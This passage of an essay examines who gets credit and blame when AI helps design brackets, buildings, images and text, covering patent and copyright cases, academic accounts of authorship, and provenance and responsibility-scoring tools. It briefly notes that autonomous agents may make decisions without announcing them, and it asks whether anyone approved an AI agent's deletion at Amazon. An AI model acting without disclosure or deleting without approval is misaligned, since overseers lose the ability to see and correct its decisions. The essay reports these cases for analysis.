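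A Federal Circuit decision of April 2026, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, made it riskier to leave an inventor off a patent, although the case did not involve AI. As Troutman Pepper Locke explains, Fortress designed railings with a Chinese supplier, whose employees Lin and Huang proposed changes that became part of the patented products. Fortress named only its own staff as inventors, and later could not complete the legal procedure for adding a missing inventor. The court held the patents invalid and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?*, rejected the argument that naming at least one inventor is enough.

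Fortress had approved the supplier's changes and put them into its product, but that did not make its staff the only inventors. If an AI system had proposed those changes, there would have been no missing person to add as an inventor. The patents' survival would then have depended on whether an AI system's ideas count as conceived by the person who adopts them, which the 2025 guidance leaves unclear.

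If they do not, a single claim without a human inventor could act as a "poison pill" and invalidate the whole patent, according to a warning reported by 商傳媒. If the bracket engineer later designed an inventive fastening, the employer might lose the patent on it by also claiming the AI system's ribs.

Nixon Peabody advises employers to collect prompts specific enough to show that the AI system was carrying out a person's instructions, or evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards. Such records may not be enough to establish inventorship. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes development records that show plenty of human activity but not who conceived the invention. Nixon Peabody also suggests keeping some AI-made inventions as trade secrets. That would do little to protect a bracket, because a competitor could buy one and measure it.

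### Germany's inventor with a note

Every country in Brooks Kushman's survey that examines patent applications before granting them requires a human inventor. Germany has made it easier to name the person who used the AI system as inventor. Its Federal Court of Justice accepted a form that named Thaler as inventor and added that he "prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention". In the court's view, a person can be the inventor even if AI contributed substantially.

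The bracket engineer would probably find it easier to be named as inventor in Germany than under the USPTO's 2024 test. But the German court was deciding whether the form was acceptable, so it did not need to work out how much of the invention was Thaler's. It treated the note about DABUS as legally irrelevant. The note resembles the Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag, since it discloses the AI system's part without making the system a co-inventor.

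### Copyright in the drawings

Thaler also tried to register a copyright in a picture, listing an AI system as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that the author must be human. Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* that the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026. This left the ruling in place but did not endorse it. Because Thaler had named the machine as sole author, the case did not settle how much a person must add to AI output.

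In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the result. A prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how that idea is expressed. Revising the prompt many times makes no difference, in the office's view, because the user is only asking for more results to choose from.

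People can still own the copyright in what they add to AI-generated work. If an engineer gave the system a sketch and the sketch's lines remained visible in the output, copyright could cover those lines. It can also cover creative changes to AI output and a creative selection and arrangement of AI material. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the U.S. Copyright Office registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures but not the AI-generated pictures.

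Picking candidate 31 would not meet this standard, because choosing one drawing from fifty does not involve arranging anything. Moving the holes changes the drawing, but the size of a spanner determined their position, which leaves little room for creativity. The engineer might have a narrow copyright in a cutaway view added by hand. The employer would normally own that copyright, because US law treats the employer as the author of work that employees create as part of their jobs.

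### Brackets and buildings

Copyright would give the bracket little protection even if the engineer had drawn every line. The US Copyright Act protects only those artistic features of a useful article that are separable from its function. Copyright could cover the drawings themselves, which would stop a competitor from photocopying them but not from making the bracket. A design patent can protect an article's ornamental appearance, but the USPTO applies the same inventorship test to design patents as to other inventions.

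Buildings have stronger protection. Since 1990 the Copyright Act has covered architectural works, including a building's overall form and the arrangement of its spaces, though not standard features such as ordinary doors and windows. Constructing a building from a copied design can therefore infringe copyright.

Architects therefore have more to lose than the bracket engineer when AI does the designing. In Gallagher's test of AI drafting, the human sketches came first, so their arrangement of the house should be protected wherever it is visible in the finished drawings. But an architect who asks for an apartment block and approves what the system produces may have no copyright in the layout, so a rival might be free to build the same one.

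### Allen's 600 prompts

Jason Allen is asking a federal court in Colorado to reject the Copyright Office's view of prompting. He made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* by giving more than 600 prompts to the image generator Midjourney. The picture won first place at the Colorado State Fair, but the office refused to register it. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court decision that a photographer can be an author.

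In January 2026 the Copyright Office asked the judge to uphold its refusal, arguing that Allen was claiming expression that Midjourney had created (Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists the filings). *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (Currier, 2026) reports the office's position that users who refine AI output must limit their claim to their own contributions. The case was still pending when Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* on 28 May 2026.

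The photographer in *Sarony* posed the sitter, chose the costume and arranged the light. A Midjourney user may describe all these things, but the system determines how they look. Allen's best reply is that the 600 prompts may not have been separate random attempts. They steered the image if each one corrected something in the last picture and the results moved steadily towards what Allen had in mind, but the number of prompts alone does not show whether this happened.

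A victory for Allen could matter a good deal to an architect who directs a model through many revisions of a building, but it might not help the bracket engineer, who wrote one prompt and accepted most of the result.

### Credit in degrees

Patent and copyright law credit particular people who contributed enough. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024) argue in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs* that it is misleading to ask for "the creator" of an AI output. In their view, which they call collective-centered creation, a group produces the output and its members deserve different degrees of credit. The group can include users, the people whose work trained the system, and the system itself. Developers are responsible for a system's general tendencies but are usually not co-creators of a particular output.

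To judge a contribution, Khosrowi and colleagues ask how the output would have differed without it, how precisely the contributor could steer the result, and how original the contribution was. A user who refines prompts until a picture matches an intention has a strong claim, unlike one who types "cat on a mat" and accepts whatever appears. The bracket engineer is closer to the second user, but would have rejected a bracket that could not hold the pump, and they count the ability to intervene as a form of control. They do not consider what users do to an output afterwards, so their account leaves out the fixing holes.

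The main objection is that nobody can reliably work out the shares. Khosrowi and colleagues admit that it is hard to know what would have happened without a given contribution, but reply that courts routinely answer such questions. Courts, however, usually ask about a few people's acts. If the AI system learned from 10,000 bracket drawings, removing any one would probably have left candidate 31 unchanged. Each draftsperson would seem to deserve almost nothing, although candidate 31 might not have existed without any of their drawings. Crediting the draftspeople as a group avoids this result, but someone would still have to decide who belongs to the group and what it is owed.

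Their view still describes the bracket's origins more accurately than a patent could, because it includes the earlier designers. A patent would name them only if they had helped conceive this particular bracket.

### Authorship as accountability

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, treats an author as someone accountable for a work, who can defend it, respond to challenges, revise or withdraw it, and bear the consequences. Many people and machines may contribute to a work, but Cao thinks its authorship must rest with a human who can answer for it. The asymmetry between credit and blame that Porsdam Mann and colleagues described partly motivates this view.

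One objection is that someone can be held responsible for a work without having created any of it. Jack Gillum was held responsible for the Hyatt's split hanger rods, but the fabricator proposed them. The asymmetry doesn't show who created a work either. If AI users bear too much blame, that is a reason to blame them less or pay them more, but it does not make them authors.

Cao partly avoids this objection by also requiring that a person's reasons shape the work as it develops. Choosing the final version is not enough if the system has set all the options. The creator's reasons must be able to change in response to what the system produces, and those changes must redirect the work. The engineer would have a better claim after noticing that the ribs on the first fifty brackets trapped dirt, deciding that easy cleaning mattered more than saving the last few grams, and asking for a different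 kind of shape.

With this addition, however, accountability no longer identifies the author. Two engineers could be equally willing to defend the bracket, but only the one whose reasons had shaped it would be its author. An engineer can invent good reasons for a choice after making it. Cao excludes such reasons, but in practice an outsider may be unable to recognise them.

### Answering for a design without creating it

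If the bracket is part of a structure that a licensed engineer has to seal, that engineer is responsible for all of it, including ribs that perhaps no person conceived. Under patent and copyright law, however, approving a design does not by itself make someone its inventor or author.

Testing a design, however thoroughly, may not make someone its inventor. An engineer who spends a week testing candidate 31 for cracks does more for its safety than anyone else, but has normally only confirmed that an existing design works. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, a successful experiment can sometimes complete the conception, but a strength test on a steel bracket is unlikely to do so. A student who thought of the rib pattern would be its inventor and would have no duty to check its strength. The declaration that inventors have to sign states that they believe they are the original inventors,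 not that the invention is safe.

The rules differ for good reason. Patents and copyrights restrict what everyone else may do, so it is fair to require a human contribution. If approving a design were enough, a firm could approve all fifty brackets in an afternoon and keep competitors from using any of them. But the people working beneath the pump need someone to answer for the bracket, whoever thought of it. If only inventors or authors could be responsible, a design produced almost entirely by AI might have nobody to answer for it.

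This difference can give an employer conflicting incentives about what to record. A note that the AI system chose the ribs and the engineer tested them for a week is good evidence of care, but it could help a competitor challenge the patent. A note that the engineer directed every feature supports the patent but would make the engineer look more blameworthy if a rib cracked.

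## Tracing and measuring who contributed what

Either note about the bracket could be false, and inspecting the finished part would not show it, because the ribs look the same whether the engineer asked for them or accepted them from the AI system. A provenance record, a log of which person or system contributed what and when, can preserve some of that history.

Written work can mislead in the same way. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) imagine two students. One types every word of an essay, but an AI system proposed its thesis and restructured its main paragraphs. The other sets every goal and constraint over a hundred exchanges and uses the AI only to type. A teacher who judged by who did the typing would give more credit to the first student, who did less of the thinking.

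### What people remember a week later

People cannot reliably fill in the missing history from memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 184 adults in the US and UK worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they gave five ideas of one to three words each, and later wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped them with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, covering all four combinations of help and no help. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow.

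About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had not written. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had worded it alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated accuracy.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
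| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

An accuracy of 37.7% is worse than guessing, so forgetting alone does not explain it. The test showed the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% of participants said they used the writing style as a clue. Someone who recognised their own wording could easily conclude that the idea was theirs too. These participants rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

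People also lost credit because of these errors. When participants came up with an idea themselves and the chatbot helped write the sentence, they wrongly attributed about a third of these ideas to work with AI.

An engineer would probably remember a building's main structural decision better than one of 40 brief ideas. But a drawing set contains hundreds of small decisions, and an engineer who describes an AI system's layout in their own words is working in the way that participants remembered worst. A statement about AI use written months later could therefore be honest but wrong, which is a reason to write it during the work.

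### Tracing requirements through a conversation

Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, a program that analyses the conversation behind a piece of work. Its basic unit is the requirement, a condition that the result either meets or does not, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. Language models carry out most of the analysis:

1. One model splits each message into separate actions, such as asking or suggesting. It labels an action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither, and links it to an intended result, such as a travel plan.
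2. Another model lists the requirements for each result and records who created, revised or deleted them.
3. The program looks for earlier messages similar in meaning to the one that created a requirement. A model then judges whether each action in them influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. The program gives indirect influence 1 to 3 points and direct influence 4 or 5, then adds up the points for each party.

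Suppose an AI system asks an engineer whether any floor will hold heavy storage, and the engineer replies that the third floor must carry archive shelving. The engineer gets 5 points for creating the requirement. If the AI gets 2 points under the scoring model for the indirect influence of its question, the engineer's share of the credit is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. If credit went only to whoever stated the requirement, the engineer's share would be 100%.

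Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for only 11–26% of the influence on goals, but for nearly all the execution. It rarely set the overall aim but contributed much more to the detailed requirements. In a comparison of three kinds of task, chatbots introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

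The figures for autonomous agents were much lower, at 5%, 18% and 6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents took less initiative in shaping goals. But CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states in the conversation, so the low figures could also mean that the agents made decisions without announcing them. In simulations, forcing agents to send a message before each action raised their share of requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%.

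If an AI system drafts a beam schedule and assumes an ordinary office load without saying so, CoTrace treats the load as part of the product, not as a requirement. Because of this limit, the trace could miss the decision that later makes the floor sag.

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and accepted 92–97% of the items at each stage. Some of the errors gave the human too much credit, such as when CoTrace credited the user with a specific requirement that the AI had derived from the user's broad goal. The choice of model also affects the results. Replacing the usual model with Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced a fairly similar ranking of conversations by the user's influence (a correlation of 0.84), but a small Llama model divided the work into requirements very differently.

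Kim and colleagues had ten people plan a trip with an AI system and rate each side's contribution before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. After seeing it, participants lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the plan by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine said they had noticed something new. One agreed with the results but realised that "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

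The ratings are weaker evidence about those small decisions than the comments are. The large drop was in the ratings for execution, while the average rating of the AI's influence on goals fell by only 0.4 points. Participants may also have moved their ratings towards the scores on the screen. One participant objected that CoTrace gave no credit for the thought that went into choosing among the AI's options. The engineer who picked candidate 31 from fifty brackets could make the same complaint.

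### Roop's map of an edited image

Roop, an experimental image editor, records contributions by their location in the image instead of by requirement. In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) built it to compare a record of editing with users' own views of what they had contributed.

In Roop, the user uploads a picture and describes the mood they want. One AI model suggests parts of the picture to change, and another outlines them. When the user opens a region, such as the sky, the system offers two or three edits. The user can preview, apply or reject them, ask for similar ones, or request something different in a chat. The user can also paint over any area with a brush and describe a change. Roop stores each of these actions with the region it affected.

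To summarise the record, Roop gives each region a score:

score = chat messages + previews + requests for similar edits + 1 if the user rejected a suggestion + 1 if the user applied one

It then ranks the regions and colours them from blue, for the least activity, to red, for the most. Regions edited with the brush automatically get the maximum. Suppose the user sends two messages about the sky, previews three edits and applies one, for a score of 6. If the only other region is the sea, with a score of 5, the sky turns red and the sea blue, which is the largest possible contrast for a difference of one point.

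Twenty people at a software company edited one picture with Roop and another with a version of it that made no suggestions. Fourteen rated their creative role lower when the AI made suggestions, four rated it higher, and two saw no difference. The participants then circled the parts of the Roop picture they considered their own work, the AI's or shared, before seeing the coloured map.

Participants often agreed with the map about where they had acted but disagreed about what that meant. Eleven participants separated the decision to make a change from decisions about how it looked. One had asked for zombies without any particular kind in mind, and objected to being credited for them on the map. A more detailed map would not solve this, because the person and the AI had made different decisions about the same zombies.

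The amount of activity was also a poor guide to credit. One participant felt that repeatedly redirecting the AI was "the heavy lifting" and a reason to be credited. Another, whose record could look much the same, spent a long time correcting a road, gave up, and credited the AI with the result.

The history did help people remember. Six participants reconsidered something after reading it. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's work, then remembered giving specific opinions about them and called them shared. The participant who had given up on the road also recalled a forgotten request, but still credited the AI.

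Some of the disagreement came from the way Sahni and colleagues presented the map. They warn that the score measures activity, not creative contribution, but during the sessions they described the colours in terms of human and AI creative effort. The automatic maximum for brush edits also caused complaints. A plain list of actions might have caused fewer.

A score like Roop's would be particularly unfair to approvers. An engineer who opens a drawing, studies it for an hour and accepts it without changes would score 2, for one preview and one acceptance, and so would an engineer who accepts it after five seconds. Roop uses elapsed time only to break ties. A record of design work has to include the checks that found nothing wrong, or careful approval will look the same as approval without checking.

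### Labels that disappear on approval

Companies have trouble building even simple attribution into their products. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do, 2025) reports interviews by IBM researchers with 12 people who worked on AI products at a large multinational company. Some products labelled the result with a phrase such as "assisted by" and the tool's name. Others showed which entries in a table came from AI. Three interviewees said their products did not attribute AI content, and some of them did not know whether any rule required attribution.

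The interviewees said it was difficult to follow content through repeated edits by several people, especially when it moved between different companies' software. They also said it was difficult to decide which contributions mattered. One interviewee described a document in which AI had written all the text but the person had made all the connections between the ideas. Another asked whether a chart was entirely AI-generated if the user had requested it and then guided several changes.

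Two designers of data tools chose to remove the colour from AI-generated entries once a person reviewed or revised them. This keeps the table tidy and reflects the reviewer's sense of ownership. But if the software keeps no other record, removing the colour erases the record of the AI's contribution just as a person accepts responsibility for the entry. Someone investigating an error could not then tell whether the reviewer had typed it or approved it.

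He and Do also found a use for much simpler information that does not measure anyone's contribution. Users of one data tool wanted the name of the last human reviewer so that they could ask that person about an entry.

### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Even a complete history does not say how much responsibility each party has. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for anything that helped cause an outcome:

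degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party alone. Something that was not a cause scores 0.

| Situation | *k* | Score for each approver or winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two approvals is enough, and both people approve | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both approvals are required, and both people approve | 0 | 1 |
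| A candidate wins 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| A candidate wins 6–5 | 0 | 1 |

If either approval is enough, withholding one changes nothing unless the other approver also refuses. If both are required, either person could have stopped the work by refusing. Their scores of 1 add up to 2, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total, and a court could not use them directly to divide compensation.

The measure counters the common excuse that someone else also approved the work. If each firm that stamped the Hyatt shop drawings could have stopped the work by refusing, each scores 1, however many others stamped them. But if any one of ten people can approve a change and all ten do, each scores 1/10, even though each may have had the same duty to check.

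The score is less useful for distinguishing an approver from an AI system. The floor would not have been overloaded without both the wrong load in the draft and the engineer's approval, so each scores 1. The score also doesn't account for whether the engineer could have known about the archive.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the average responsibility the person should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

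An engineer who thought there was a 2% chance of a dangerous error in the schedule would have a degree of blame of 0.02 if the error caused the floor to sag. The degree of blame rises to nearly 1 if the calculation instead uses what the engineer should have known, and reading the client's brief would have made the error obvious. The formula doesn't specify which state of knowledge to use. That depends on how carefully a competent engineer would have checked, which is usually what the parties dispute. By design, the definitions also leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them.

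### Measuring how far a person departs from the AI

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's contribution over many decisions. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. When a person makes the final choice after receiving an AI system's recommendation, their formula is:

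responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

*X* is the person's decision and *Y* is the AI's recommendation. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the decision, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. Someone who always follows the AI scores 0, and someone whose decisions are unrelated to its recommendations scores 1.

Suppose an AI system recommends approval for half of the proposals and rejection for the other half, and the person departs from both recommendations equally often. The person's decisions are then evenly split too, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. For someone who follows the AI 98% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is:

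−(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits

For someone who follows it 70% of the time, it is:

−(0.70 × log₂ 0.70 + 0.30 × log₂ 0.30) ≈ 0.88 bits

Their responsibility scores are therefore 0.14 and 0.88.

Arbitrary disagreement raises the score. A person who ignored the proposals and decided by tossing a coin would get the maximum of 1. An engineer who overruled the AI in 2% of cases would get 0.14, whether those were the cases where the AI was wrong or a random 2%. Paying bonuses for high scores would therefore encourage people to reject good work.

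Douer and Meyer offer the score as a measure of causal influence, not merit. They use it to show how little influence a person may have despite having the final say. In their calculations, when the person and the AI had similar priorities but the AI was more than twice as good at telling the cases apart, the person's score fell below 20%. They warn that people in this position may lose motivation or interfere more than they should. They also warn that calling such people responsible for bad outcomes can expose them to unjustified liability, which is Elish's concern about moral crumple zones.

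*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour in two laboratory experiments on classification. The predictions correlated strongly with participants' measured influence and with their own sense of responsibility. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system too little, which raised their measured responsibility above the level that was optimal under the model.

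The formula also needs care when an AI drafts designs and a person approves them. A drafting tool normally offers its draft for approval and never recommends rejecting it. If an analyst records only "approve" or "reject", the AI's recommendation is always the same and explains none of the person's decisions, so even an engineer who rejects only one draft in 1,000 scores 1. To get a sensible answer, the analyst would have to compare the contents of the drafts and the final designs.

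This score is an average that assumes steady behaviour over many events, so it is poorly suited to a dispute, which usually concerns only one. Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore add two measures for a single decision in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One compares what the person believed with what they would have believed using only the AI's information, and using only their own. Investigators seldom know these beliefs, but an engineer who writes down the expected load on each floor before opening the AI's draft leaves some evidence of them.

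The other measure asks how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew:

reasonableness = *e*^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

The best action scores 1, and one that is worse by 1 unit scores about 0.37. An arbitrary rejection of a sound design would get a low score, which answers much of the objection about random disagreement. But the score depends on the units. If the analyst measures the same loss in units one-tenth the size, the score drops from about 0.37 to less than 0.0001. Someone also has to put a value on a delayed project and on a small risk of collapse, and the two sides in a lawsuit would probably choose different values.

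*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) calculates the share of the information in a generated text that comes from the person's input. That may suit a long essay, but it doesn't measure how important the information is. For example, a note that one floor will hold an archive might change only a few numbers in a long beam schedule, but those numbers would matter more than the rest of the page.

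### Contribution dissolution and judgments that nobody owns

Contributions are harder to separate when several people bring AI-influenced ideas to a team. Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?* describes plans for an October 2026 workshop in Salt Lake City on this problem, which the organisers call "contribution dissolution". For example, an AI system that tidies meeting notes may rearrange the argument so that one person's idea appears to be another's. A log of prompts might not reveal the change, because the people at the meeting may never have typed their ideas.

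The workshop included an exercise on what the organisers call the documentation trap. Participants would receive a finished report, its earlier drafts and a full log of the team's exchanges with AI, then work out whose ideas had survived and who should be accountable if something went wrong.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a paper for the same workshop, argues that even a good trace cannot settle accountability. A trace can show that an AI system suggested a criticism in a review of a scientific paper, but not whether the reviewer was allowed to use it, whether using it should reduce the reviewer's credit, or who must put things right if the criticism is wrong. Those answers depend on the reviewer's duties and the rules of the field. The log could also look the same whether the reviewer examined the criticism and can defend it or copied it without understanding it.

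In an exercise by Kim and colleagues, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to examine how two students had used AI on an assignment. They found broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student 0 and the other left the same student's mark at 100. They disagreed about what the assignment allowed, or about how seriously to take a breach, and more detail in the trace would not have resolved the disagreement.

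Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints" instead of a record of every prompt. An institution would identify the decisions that matter most and require a named person to understand each one, endorse it, answer challenges to it and take responsibility for correcting it. For a building, these decisions might include the assumed use of each floor and the design of unusual connections.

A checkpoint risks becoming one more signature, like Jack Gillum's seal on the Hyatt's structural drawings. It would help only if someone sometimes asked the named person to explain the decision, as Linux maintainers can question the person who submits a patch.

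Ye also warns that detailed records can become surveillance. Workers who expect to lose credit for using AI have reason to switch to private tools that leave no log. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think they were lazy. An employer that wants an accurate record therefore has to avoid counting each use of AI against the worker.

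### What a record can do in a dispute

A trace can establish some of the facts even when it can't establish who is to blame. A record of the disputed telephone call in the Hyatt case would have shown whether the fabricator asked for approval, though not who should have calculated the load. A log could show whether anyone at Amazon approved Kiro's deletion.

One of He and Do's interviewees imagined people using attribution records in court to find out who was responsible and to clear others of wrongdoing. In the case of the sagging floor, which records would be useful depends on the question being asked.

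| Disputed fact | Useful record | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI system received information about the archive | The notes and files supplied to it | Whose duty it was to include the information |
| Whether the engineer could see the assumed load | The draft as the engineer saw it | Whether a careful engineer would have noticed the error |
| Whether the engineer checked the load | Calculations, comments and earlier versions | Whether the check was good enough |
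| Whether the engineer had a real chance to refuse | Deadlines, workload and messages to managers | How much of the blame belongs to the employer |

The last row is easy to leave out, because software for drafting and review seldom records why someone was in a hurry. A log that contains only the engineer's clicks would make the engineer's part more visible than the manager's. The employer also usually controls the log and can choose which parts to release. Approvers would be better protected if they could keep their own record of what they saw and checked, and of any request for more time.

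Such a record can be short. North Carolina already expects engineers to document how they validated an AI tool's results, and a kernel developer can explain in a cover letter what an Assisted-by label leaves out. For the beam schedule, a useful entry might record that the AI system proposed the sizes, the engineer compared the load on every floor with the client's brief, and the third floor failed the comparison. If the engineer writes it on the day of the check, nobody has to rely on memory two years later.
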